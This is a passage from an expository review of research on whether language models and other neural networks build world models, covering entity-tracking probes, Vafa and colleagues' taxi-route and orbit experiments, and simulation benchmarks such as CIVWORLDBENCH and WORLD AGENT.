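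### Keeping track of things that move

In *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance*, Drożdż and Heilbron (2026) tested people and language models on short stories about someone tidying a room. The character moves up to four objects between containers, and the reader must say where one of them ended up. The 48 human participants had 40 seconds to read each story and 15 seconds to answer. Their accuracy on open questions fell from 87% for the simplest stories to 65% for the hardest that they read. Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion parameters (adjustable weights), stayed close to perfect at every level.

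Much smaller models also did well when tested on whether they gave a correct continuation a higher probability than an incorrect one. In Pythia, a family of openly published models, accuracy rose from 53.5% at 70 million parameters, barely above chance, to 89.6% at 12 billion. It reached the human level at 410 million. Replacing the objects with made-up words or absurd choices, such as a volcano in a drawer, changed accuracy by no more than three percentage points, so the models weren't just guessing from where objects are usually found, such as keys in boxes.

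The study tested only the models' answers, and a model could get a perfect score without keeping track of the room. In every example that Drożdż and Heilbron print for the open questions, the correct answer is the last container mentioned in the last sentence that names the object. This rule would work just as well with nonsense words.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied the mechanism using texts that list the contents of seven boxes, describe objects being put in, removed or moved, and end with "Box 1 contains the". They trained linear probes on the activity at the last word in CodeLlama, a 13-billion-parameter model trained heavily on computer code. Probes trained to identify which box each object was in were right less than 30% of the time for objects the text had mentioned, where chance was about 12%. Probes trained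 to detect only whether an object was in the box named at the end approached 90% accuracy, where chance was 50%.

Tang and colleagues concluded that the model gathers the relevant facts from earlier in the text once the question makes clear which box matters, rather than keeping track of all seven boxes as it reads. It gathers these facts at roughly the same time, and they found no sign that it applied the changes one after another across its layers. A failed linear probe may only mean that the researchers chose the wrong labels, as happened with Othello-GPT, but this conclusion also rests on edits and on predictions that proved correct.

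The predictions came from how the model handles removal. After "Remove the jar from Box 2", probes could detect that the jar was gone both at the word "jar" and at the box number. Erasing the signal at the box number did not change the answer, but erasing it at "jar" made the model answer as if the jar were still there. The model was therefore marking the jar as removed from everywhere, not from Box 2 in particular. In the standard test each object appears only once, so this shortcut never causes a mistake. Tang and colleagues wrote three kinds of text in which the shortcut should cause mistakes, and also tested Llama 3.1 70B on them.

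| What the text describes | Object wrongly dropped, CodeLlama 13B | Object wrongly dropped, Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Someone "removes" a hat from a box it isn't in | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each hold a pill, and someone removes one pill | 56% | 27% |
| Someone removes a peach and then puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

In the hat and pill texts, erasing the removal mark restored the missing object in 59% to 74% of the failures, which supports the explanation. The larger model made fewer mistakes and almost never lost the peach, so size seems to help. Both models are well behind those in use at the end of 2026, so these percentages shouldn't be applied to current systems. But current systems could also pass a standard test for a reason that stops working when the situation changes slightly.

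### When a readable fact goes unused

A network may lack a world model even when a probe can read a fact from it. The network may not use the fact, may encode it properly only for familiar inputs, or may encode the current state without encoding how it changes. CodeLlama, for example, did not use the signal at the box number, although it was the more informative of the two signals because it specified which box the object had left.

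*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports a similar case. It tested language models on sequences generated by a hidden state that changes at random, so the best predictions require a running estimate of that state. Probes could read this estimate from the models' activity, and in some models replacing it changed the predictions. In OLMo-2-1B, a small open model, a probe read the estimate well, but even replacing all the activity at the chosen point had no effect on the predictions.

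*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's answers depend on the same information that a probe uses to distinguish true statements from false ones. The study split the model's activity into features, each responding to a particular kind of content. Only about 12% of the features that mattered most to the probe were also among those to which the model's answers were most sensitive. Removing these shared features changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

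A model that gives a wrong answer may still encode the correct one. In one condition of *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct value on 74% of the trials in which the model output a wrong one. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) paired each question about whether one thing causes another with its reverse. Probes could read the direction of cause and effect from models whose yes-or-no answers failed to express it. But this does not help someone who relies on the model's wrong answer.

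### Unfamiliar situations

Planning tasks let researchers check both what a model encodes and what it outputs, on familiar problems and on harder ones. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) fine-tuned the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages by air. On new problems of the usual size, between 97% and 100% of its plans contained only valid actions. Linear probes separated valid next actions from invalid ones almost perfectly, but were less consistent on the state itself. They detected whether the robot arm was empty but did poorly on which block was on top of which, the fact that defines a stack. Emami and colleagues note that this may be partly because any given pair of blocks is rarely stacked, which makes the probe harder to train.

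When the model was trained on random sequences of valid block moves, its output ranked every valid next action above every invalid one in 80% of the test plans. When it was trained on the shortest plans, the figure was only 9%, although probes distinguished valid from invalid actions just as clearly. The second model may still have used what it encoded, because the shortest plans never contain a valid but pointless action, and a model that imitates them well should give such actions a low probability.

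The results on larger problems are harder to explain away. The models were trained on problems with three to five blocks. With six, the model trained on random sequences reached none of its goals, while the one trained on the shortest plans reached 59%, which fell to 6% with ten blocks. The probes still separated valid actions from invalid ones. Emami and colleagues didn't edit the models' internal activity, so we can't tell whether the models used this information to plan. Knowing which moves the rules allow is also not enough to find a route to the goal.

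For spatial questions in ordinary language, the encoding itself is weaker. In *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026), probes explained at most 37% to 40% of the variation in spatial facts, even on the tasks where they did best. Patching the middle layers changed the models' answers, so the encoding had some effect, but it wasn't shared across different kinds of spatial task and it faded in the final layers. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found similar fading in GPT-OSS-20B, where probes could read an agent's position and goal on a grid most clearly from the middle layers. The fading alone is not a concern, because the last layers have to turn the encoded information into a next word. It is a more serious limitation for a general system if its encoding works for one way of describing a room and not for another.

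### States without dynamics

Most probes test for a state, such as a board or the position of a cup. There is less evidence that networks also encode a transition function, which predicts how an action changes a state. Othello-GPT encodes something related, since Nanda and colleagues could read which discs had just changed colour, and editing that signal changed the predicted moves. But the network never applies these changes to an earlier board, and CodeLlama doesn't update its record of what the boxes contain one step at a time either. Both work out the present state from the whole history when they need it. This can give the right answer, but it doesn't show that the network could predict what an action would do to a given state.

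*RigidBench* (2026) tested what Wan, a video generator, encodes about physical objects and whether it uses that information. Probes could easily read where objects were and whether they were touching. Removing the directions that encoded position made Wan's predictions much worse, so the model was using them. Velocity was hard to recover, yet predicting whether a sliding glass will stop before the edge of a table requires knowing its speed as well as its position.

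Researchers can test a transition directly by inserting a state and an action into a network and checking which state appears next. Beckmann and colleagues did this with a small network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan, inserting an intersection and a turn. For 76.6% of the streets they tested, the signal for the correct next intersection grew the most, but the network still made illegal turns on long journeys.

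## Can accurate prediction hide a wrong model?

A network that makes an occasional illegal turn among thousands of legal ones might have a good street map that it sometimes misreads, or it might have no coherent map at all. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that the usual accuracy score doesn't distinguish these cases, and they propose two tests that do.

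### Why a legal next move proves little

A tray that holds up to three glasses is an example of a deterministic finite automaton, a system with a finite list of states and a rule that fixes the next state after each move. The state is the number of glasses on the tray. The two moves are adding a glass (A), which is illegal when the tray is full, and removing one (R), which is illegal when it is empty.

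A tray with one glass and a tray with two allow the same next moves, A or R. They differ only in longer sequences, such as AA, which is legal from one glass but not from two. So checking only the next move can't reveal that a network confuses the two trays.

Larger trays make the problem worse. Suppose the tray holds 1,000 glasses, and a network ignores the history, always giving A and R a probability of one half each. It has no information about how many glasses there are, yet both moves are legal at 999 of the 1,001 possible counts. Vafa and colleagues' own example is a version of Connect 4 with 1,000 rows, where a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. They prove that a network has recovered the rules completely if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every possible history. A network that is almost perfect may not have recovered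 them, because its few mistakes may fall in the only places where the state affects which moves are legal.

Their tests use longer continuations. A network "accepts" a continuation if it gives every move in it a probability above 1%. "Sequence compression" uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as A and AAR, which both leave one glass on the tray. The network should accept the same continuations after both. "Sequence distinction" uses histories that lead to different states, such as A and AA. Some continuations are valid after one history but not the other, and distinction recall is the share of these that the network accepts after the valid history and rejects after the other. Distinction precision is the share of the network's distinctions that are real.

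The half-and-half network treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has zero distinction recall. A network that memorized each history separately could do well on distinction recall but fail the compression test.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to transformers that had learned to give directions. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training example was an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. One dataset used the shortest routes, another used the shortest routes after random changes to street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third used random walks. They trained a network with 89 million parameters on the first dataset and networks with 1.5 billion parameters on the other two.

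All three networks scored very well on the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of their routes between new pairs of places were valid, and the first network found the shortest route 97% of the time. Nearly all their top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe could identify the current intersection from their activity more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then forced detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal one that kept the destination reachable.

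| Training routes | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of turns | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest with traffic | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 40 tokens. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of routes that long would include at least one. The first network failed on about the same share, so a single detour was usually enough to make it fail.

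Training on the shortest routes may partly explain the low distinction scores without implying a wrong model. Like the block-stacking model trained on the shortest plans, a network that imitates these routes should reject legal but roundabout moves. The compression scores are harder to explain this way, because two cars at the same intersection with the same destination have the same shortest routes ahead of them. The compression test is strict, though, since a pair of histories fails if just one of 30 sampled continuations is acceptable after the first history and not after the second. The result also depends on how far ahead the test looks. The random-walk network scored 100% on compression when the researchers compared only the next turn.

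Vafa and colleagues drew a map of the city implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. Their program used real streets wherever it could and added an imaginary one only when a route required it. The map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the network's own error rate, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan. Random slips by a system with the right map therefore don't fully explain the network's errors. But the map shows only which streets would make the network's routes legal, and the network itself may contain nothing that resembles it.

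Detours also lowered scores more when the researchers substituted the legal turn that the network ranked lowest. With detours at 75% of turns, this choice reduced the random-walk network's score from 74% to 51%. Other researchers have since used the detour method against chess models.

Later work suggests that the choice of training routes matters more than the amount of training. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a network on the shortest routes for 30 passes through the data. It produced valid routes 99.3% of the time, but its compression score was still only 0.11, and detours at 1% of turns cut its valid routes to 69%. Training it to predict several turns ahead, with extra constraints on its internal activity, raised the compression score only to 0.14 and valid routes with detours only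 to 73%.

The random walks gave better results. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trained transformers on them for six passes instead of the original single pass. An ordinary transformer reached 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes with detours at 75% of turns. A second version, which was also trained to predict its own next internal state, reached 0.71 on compression and completed 95% of those routes. Both versions scored 100% on legal next turns, so that score does not distinguish them.

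Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. A network trained on championship games and one trained on random legal games both played legally when left alone. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression and the random-game network scored 0.98. When the researchers replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship network completed 5% of its games legally and the random-game network 97%. Expert players avoid most legal moves, so their games give little information about what happens after an unusual one. General systems are likely to have a similar gap, because most of what people record is purposeful behaviour.

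### Orbits without gravity

A network could pass both tests on its training task and still be unable to apply what it has learned to a new one. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, studied this with planets. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to cannonballs and tides. According to this law, the force between two bodies depends on their masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them:

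F = G m₁m₂ / r²

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins so that every coordinate became a token, and trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on the resulting 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the true values (R² > 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Even 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets hadn't moved.

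They then fine-tuned this network to output forces. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the points, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. They passed its new predictions to a symbolic regression program, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. The program produced a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which doesn't involve distance.

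As a check, the researchers ran the same search on predictions from a simple program. The program received the true masses, positions and velocities, and based each answer on the two most similar training cases. This time, the search found Newton's law in all five samples.

The formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions behind them. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, so the formulas may differ only because the search program fit noise in different ways. The comparison was also uneven, because the simple program received each planet's mass while the network received only positions. A planet's mass has almost no effect on its own orbit, so the network could hardly infer it. Vafa and colleagues partly made up for this by giving the network two correct forces from each test orbit.

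Two of their other results show that missing masses can't be the whole explanation. In the test on our solar system, they rescaled the forces for each planet, which removed the effect of its mass, and the network still did badly. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose movements do reveal both masses. The formula fitted to its predictions, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was also wrong.

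### What a network infers from a few examples

The force test covers one new task, and a network might fail it for reasons specific to forces. The 2025 paper therefore introduces a general test, the inductive bias probe, which measures how a network generalizes from small amounts of new data. Despite its name, the probe doesn't read the network's internal activity.

In the tray example, suppose a network has learned from long sequences of A and R. A researcher gives each possible count of glasses a random label of 0 or 1, for example 1 for an empty tray, 0 for one glass, 0 for two and 1 for three. The researcher fine-tunes the network on a few histories with these labels and has it label others. If none of the examples leaves two glasses on the tray, either label is a reasonable guess for that count, but all histories that leave two glasses should get the same label. The researcher repeats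 this many times, each time starting from the original network with new random labels.

Vafa and colleagues compute two scores. Here m(x) is the label that the fine-tuned network gives history x, and the probabilities are averages over many pairs of histories and many labellings:

R-IB = P( m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to the same state )

D-IB = 1 − P( m(x) = m(x′), given that x and x′ lead to different states )

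R-IB measures whether the network gives the same output for inputs in the same state, and D-IB measures whether it gives different outputs for inputs in different states. A network that always answers 0 gets a perfect R-IB and the worst possible D-IB, so a good model needs to score well on both. Since two different states receive the same random label half the time, the scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

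They used a related measure for orbits, where states vary continuously. They fine-tuned the network on 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of the true masses, positions and velocities. The fine-tuned network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested networks that had learned the movements of an agent along a line. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025) compares this to working out how many lily pads are in a row from a frog's calls of "left", "right" or "stay". The networks did well with two or three positions and worse with more. With five, the transformer scored 0.48 on R-IB and 0.68 on D-IB. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92. For all the designs, the top prediction was always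 legal.

On Othello, the transformer's top move was legal 99.9% of the time, but the model scored only 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. To find out what it was using instead of the board, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello networks to output the whole position. The networks often predicted a wrong board that had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, which suggests they were recovering enough of the board to choose a move.

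The probe supports this reading. The transformer was better at telling two different boards apart when their legal moves differed (0.63) than when their legal moves were the same (0.46). The other four designs showed the same pattern. Confusing two boards that have the same legal moves is like confusing a tray with one glass and a tray with two because both allow A and R.

These results are compatible with the evidence that Othello-GPT encodes the board almost perfectly, and with the 2024 compression test, on which a network trained on random Othello games got a nearly perfect score, because the tests measure different things. A network can encode the board, use it to choose moves, and still not rely on it when it learns a new task from 100 examples.

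The number of examples in the new task also matters. On the inductive bias probe, a transformer with no Othello training scored about as well as one trained on Othello moves on R-IB (0.71) and better on D-IB (0.84). But when the researchers fine-tuned both on a larger set of games to predict which colour had more discs, the Othello-trained transformer got 96% right and the other 75%. Training on moves had therefore taught the network something useful about the board that the probe didn't detect.

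### The ellipse and the force

The orbit result could come from a limit of transformers or from how this one learned. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that Vafa and colleagues' setup made Newton's law unnecessarily hard to find, and identifies three obstacles.

The first is the division of space into tokens. Each of the 7,000 bins starts with its own random vector, so two neighbouring bins are initially no more alike than two at opposite ends of the solar system. The network has to learn from the data which positions are close together. Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to try to recover the coordinates from the original orbit network's token vectors. They got an R² of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. If a network can't measure distance accurately, it can't compute a force that depends on distance.

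This diagnosis isn't conclusive, because later layers might recover distances that a linear probe can't find in the token vectors. The network must have encoded position fairly precisely somewhere to predict orbits so well.

In small experiments on waves in one dimension, Liu and colleagues measured how the quality of the map depended on the number of training tokens D and the number of bins V:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

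According to this formula, doubling the number of bins makes the map's error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data cuts the error by a little more than half. Using fewer bins reduces the error but makes predictions coarser.

Liu and colleagues preferred to give the network the coordinates as ordinary continuous numbers. This led to the second obstacle, the build-up of small errors when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions. The simulated planets soon fell into the sun or flew off into space. The researchers solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong histories. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using continuous coordinates predicted orbits better than token-based ones at every data size. Without noise, they could do worse than the token-based networks when there was a lot of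 data, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and rejected them.

Even then, a network given the last 100 positions seemed to predict the orbit much as Kepler would have, by fitting an ellipse to past positions and continuing along it, rather than by calculating the force, as Newton would have. Linear probes recovered the ellipse's dimensions and orientation with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with an R² of only about 0.9.

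The third obstacle was this long memory. Newton's laws make the next position depend only on the recent past. For a short time step Δt, it is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's last movement in a straight line, and the third bends its path towards the sun. Liu and colleagues therefore restricted the network to the last two positions. Probes now recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999, and the accuracy for the ellipse fell to about 0.9. Between these extremes, longer memories gave progressively more Kepler-like networks.

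The experiment was simpler than the one it was a response to. Every planet in it orbits a star of the same mass, so the planet's acceleration depends only on its position, and two positions are enough to calculate the third. In Vafa and colleagues' data, the heaviest stars have ten times the mass of the lightest. Two positions aren't enough to determine the star's mass, so this remedy would need at least one more position to work there.

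### Prediction did not select the model

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can learn to encode gravitational force almost perfectly. IAIFI, a US research institute for physics and AI, reports that a transformer trained on oscillating systems also internally computed the matrix exponential, a standard way of solving their equations. The failure on orbits was therefore not inherent in transformers. Vafa had not said it was. He told MIT that his team was asking only whether AI systems had made the leap from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they could.

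But the network learned Newton's law because Liu and colleagues gave it a memory of two positions, which they chose because they already knew the law's form. This force-based network also made larger errors than the ellipse-fitting one, since a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Selecting the network with the lowest prediction error would therefore have meant selecting the one that had learned Kepler's ellipses.

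Liu, in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, does not regard this as a failure. He points out that people can catch a ball without solving Newton's equations, and several world models may work equally well for a single task. An ellipse is a good model of an orbit until something outside the system, such as a passing star, deflects the planet. After that, a network that fits one ellipse to the last 100 positions would mix the old orbit with the new one until the old positions dropped out of its memory, whereas a force-based network would need only two positions from after the encounter.

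Liu and colleagues speculate that force-based models will do better in unfamiliar situations. Their evidence for both models comes only from linear probes. They did not edit the networks' internal representations to test whether the networks use the information they encode.

Liu's first suggestion for getting networks to learn Newton's laws is to train them on more varied tasks. Fitting ellipses works for one planet orbiting one star but fails for chaotic systems, such as three bodies of similar mass, while Newton's laws cover both. The suggestion agrees with the proof by Zhang and colleagues that a bias towards simplicity favours the true hidden facts only when a network has many tasks that depend on them; the orbit network had only one.

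### From small networks to general systems

The orbit and taxi networks show that a network can predict almost perfectly and still have a poor model of what produced the data. These results don't establish how often this happens in general-purpose systems, which learn from a very wide range of tasks and whose training text includes Newton's law.

Agents with an explicit world model can also perform well when that model predicts poorly. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) tested three designs of control agent on simple simulated tasks, such as swinging up a pendulum. Each agent's world model predicted the agent's future internal states from a list of actions, and the study compared these predictions with the states the agent formed from what really happened. Some agents that learned from images did well at their tasks even though the predictions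 were almost worthless. When one such agent planned with its world model alone, without its other trained parts, its performance dropped sharply. In a version trained on 30 tasks, success at a task had no clear relationship with the accuracy of the model's predictions (the correlation was −0.11). An agent's success therefore doesn't show that its world model is responsible.

Two small tests have examined this question in general language models. In the 2024 paper, Vafa and colleagues gave eight models puzzles about three people in three seats. When the clues allowed only one arrangement, GPT-4 always found it. The researchers then gave it pairs of different clue sets that left the same arrangements possible, and asked whether further statements were consistent with each set. Its compression score was only 0.21, meaning it usually accepted at least one statement after one set of clues but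 rejected it after the other. The other models scored between 0.08 and 0.53. These were general systems reasoning in ordinary language, so the gap between solving a task and tracking its state also occurs outside small specialized networks. But all eight models are now far behind the best ones, and the puzzles cover only a small part of what such models do.

In the appendix to the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues tested the reasoning models o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the force problem. They could not run the full inductive bias probe because it requires fine-tuning a model many times, and these models were proprietary. Instead, they gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments in each of five simulated systems, along with the strength of the force at ten of those moments, and asked it to predict the force at the remaining moments. They told the models that the planet was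 orbiting a sun but labelled the forces only as "outcomes". Most of the predictions were poor.

Someone who suspects an inverse-square law can work out the missing values with simple arithmetic. In the paper's printed example, multiplying the outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives about 0.0212 at each of the first two labelled moments. Dividing 0.0212 by the squared distance at any other moment gives the missing value.

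Newton's law would have appeared many times in all three models' training text, so the result doesn't show that they lacked it. They may have failed to apply it because the numbers were unlabelled, or made mistakes while writing out hundreds of calculations. Giving current models the same numbers twice, once labelled as forces and once unlabelled, would help distinguish between these explanations.

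## How well do language models predict what an action will change?

Researchers can test this by describing a situation to a general-purpose language model, naming an action, asking what will change, and comparing the answer with what happens. The difficulty is knowing what would have happened without the action. If a government cuts a tax and employment rises, employment might have risen anyway, and nobody can rerun the year without the tax cut to check. Recent tests therefore use simulated worlds, which researchers can save, alter and rerun.

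### Rerunning a simulated society

*CIVWORLDBENCH* (Li, Yu and colleagues, October 2026) tests language models on 475 worlds generated in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game. In each world, three to ten computer-controlled civilizations expand, trade, form alliances and fight for hundreds of turns. At four moments in each world, a model reads three reports on the state of the world, a summary of what happened between those reports, and each civilization's current aims.

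In one question, Hannibal Barca's civilization acquires a technology called The Republic, which unlocks a new form of government. The model forecasts how much the civilization's score will rise, giving a middle estimate and a range. It also forecasts the rise without the technology, and the difference between the two middle estimates is the technology's predicted effect.

To find the real effect, the researchers load the saved game twice, make the edit in one copy, let both run and compare the results. They also run a copy with a placebo, an edit that should matter much less, such as destroying small cities instead of large ones. Their main score, called capture, compares the predicted effects d̂ with the real effects d:

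capture = 1 − Σ|d̂ − d| / Σ|d|

Capture is 1 for a perfect set of predictions and 0 for predicting no effect every time. If an edit raises a civilization's score by 10 points and the model predicts a rise of 25, the error is 15 points and capture is −0.5. A prediction in the right direction therefore does worse than predicting no effect if it is more than twice the actual change.

### Right about the direction, wrong about the size

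The table gives results on the standard worlds for five of the eleven models the study tested, followed by two reference lines. "Ordinary forecasts" have no edit, and a model that only continued the recent trend would score 0 on them.

| | Ordinary forecasts | Direction of effect right | Capture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.33 | 65% | −0.08 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.37 | 57% | −0.25 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.34 | 61% | −0.35 |
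| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.27 | 63% | −0.60 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.03 | 57% | −0.65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with a manual and tools | 0.37 | 76% | +0.13 |
| Estimated ceiling | 0.68 | 71% | +0.39 |

All eleven models had negative capture on these worlds, which means they did worse than predicting no effect, which would score 0. Unpredictable random events in the game keep the highest possible score below 1, but they can't explain a negative one. The models overreacted. Sol changed its forecasts as much for placebos as for real edits, and Opus 5 almost as much. The question may encourage this, since announcing an event suggests that it is important.

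Opus 5 may lead in capture partly because it was more cautious, changing its forecasts less than half as much as Sol did. It also had the best record on direction, so caution isn't the whole explanation. The assisted version of Sol could beat the estimated ceiling for direction because that score excludes forecasts of no effect, which Sol made in a third of the cases.

Skill at ordinary forecasting was a poor predictor of performance on the other tasks. GLM-5.3 forecast as well as the assisted Sol but did no better than chance at ranking pairs of civilizations by hidden traits such as aggression, while Sol ranked 56% of pairs correctly. The evidence about these traits is weak, since a statistical program with much more data ranked only 59% correctly. Still, the result resembles Vafa and colleagues' finding that a network could predict orbits well without recovering what produced the data.

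Li and colleagues also combine all their measures into an index with an estimated ceiling of 100. Opus 5 scored 29, Sol scored 28, and the assisted Sol scored 51. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, scored 37, but they tested it on only 60 of the 1,900 decision points.

### Missing knowledge and memorized answers

The assisted Sol is the same network as the unassisted one, but it had a manual and could take notes and run calculations in Python. The manual explains the game's rules and the logic of the computer players, and lists patterns from 447 other worlds. With this help, Sol's capture rose from −0.60 to +0.13, and its accuracy at identifying hidden settings, such as how often disasters occur, rose from 50% to 70%. Much of the unassisted model's shortfall therefore came from missing knowledge or too little working-out, rather than an inability to reason about such a world. The researchers had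 also changed the game's code in five places, so a model that remembered the public version perfectly would still sometimes have been wrong.

A one-paragraph explanation of how the edited part of the game works had much less effect. When three smaller models received it, capture rose in some settings and fell in others, but stayed below zero in all of them.

Generated worlds also have the advantage that no training text contains their outcomes. A model may have read Freeciv's rules, but applying them to a new situation is what a world model is for. Opus 5's capture hardly changed, at −0.10, in a second set of worlds with different rules, maps and levels of difficulty, so unfamiliarity doesn't seem to have been its main problem. Among the other benchmarks Li and colleagues describe, SocietyBench guards against memorized answers by removing names and shifting dates in timelines of social events,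 and CausaLab does so by having models discover causes through experiments in artificial laboratories.

It is unclear how far skill at Freeciv carries over to the real world. The index correlates with four leaderboards for real-world forecasting (r between 0.79 and 0.95), but each comparison covers only four to six models. On the same models, a general-capability index correlated more strongly with three of the four leaderboards.

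### Counting pulleys

A model can't recall the answer to a new question, but it can still use a shortcut. *LLM world models are mental* (Robertson and Wolff, 2025) tested for shortcuts using pulley systems. A system's mechanical advantage is the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight, so an advantage of 2 halves the force. Systems with more pulleys usually have a higher advantage, so a model could estimate the advantage by counting pulleys, even though some pulleys only change the rope's direction.

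The models received each diagram as drawing code, so they had to work out the arrangement of the pulleys from text. In the first experiment, four models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, gave the exact mechanical advantage 23% to 26% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing among the five possible values. Their estimates rose with the number of pulleys and changed little or not at all with irrelevant details such as ceiling height. After the researchers controlled for the number of pulleys and other visible features, only GPT-4o's estimates still clearly rose with the true advantage.

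The second experiment paired each working system with a jumble of the same parts. On average, the models picked the working system as having the greater mechanical advantage 81% of the time. The third experiment replaced the jumble with a system whose parts were properly connected, but where pulling the rope put no force on the weight. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus then averaged 51%, which is chance, so they could recognize a jumble but couldn't trace the rope to work out whether pulling it would lift the weight.

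A conference abstract of the same work, Robertson and Wolff (2025), *LLMs have "mental" models*, covers only the first two experiments and concludes that language models manipulate internal world models like those of people. The full paper, which includes the third experiment, calls their use of these world models brittle. The tests ran between February 2024 and May 2025 on language models that are now far out of date, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems. The design is still useful because the third experiment keeps the number of every part the same and changes only whether the mechanism works.

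### Keeping a world running

The benchmark in *WORLD AGENT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether a model keeps track of consequences as they accumulate, which a question about one edit doesn't test. It gave models a story in instalments and had them use software tools to keep a record of its world up to date. If a courier brings a card to a gate and a guard uses it to open the gate, the model has to record that the card changed hands, even if the story doesn't mention it.

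At the easiest level, the researchers supplied the objects and the operations for changing them. At the middle level, the model had to define the operations itself, and at the hardest it started with only a map. All eight models did worse at the hardest level than at the easiest. Qwen-3.8-Max, the best of them, completed 94% of the requirements in the first round of the easiest level and 77% in the last round of the hardest. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash fell from 91% to 59%.

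Causal relations were the weakest part for all eight models at the hardest level, where the average pass rate was 36%, compared with 68% at the easiest. They were also the weakest part for seven models at the easiest level, but at the middle level seven models did worst at building the operations. To score a causal relation, a program checks only that both events took place and that the cause ended before the effect began, which doesn't test whether a model can work out what causes what. Part of the low score may also reflect missing events, because when a model leaves out an event, every relation that includes it fails. If a model recorded 70% of events and its omissions were independent, both events in a pair would be present only 49% of the time.

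The benchmark's other half asks for predictions in small worlds without randomness, such as a leaking space station. The model must list every fact that will change and its new value, and it scores 1 only if the list is complete and correct. Models scored between 0.24 and 0.72 when they had the detailed rules and predicted without feedback, and between 0.03 and 0.15 when they had only general descriptions of the same processes.

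Chen and colleagues draw too strong a conclusion when they take this as a sign that models depend on the text of the rules and haven't mastered how the world works. The general descriptions leave out numbers that, as the paper's appendix explains, a model usually can't infer without feedback. For example, nobody can calculate tomorrow's air pressure in a leaking station without knowing how fast it leaks. The models scored higher, at 0.28 to 0.50, when they only had to identify which rules would take effect.

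Forecasts also got worse the further ahead they went. When models had the detailed rules, their average score fell from 0.68 at the start of a forecast to 0.44 at the end. When they had only brief descriptions of the possible actions but saw the true result after each one, it fell only from 0.43 to 0.39.

### How small errors add up

Even when a model's error rate per step is low, most of its long forecasts will contain at least one error. If a model predicts 98% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, only about 36% (0.98⁵⁰) of its 50-step forecasts will be free of errors.

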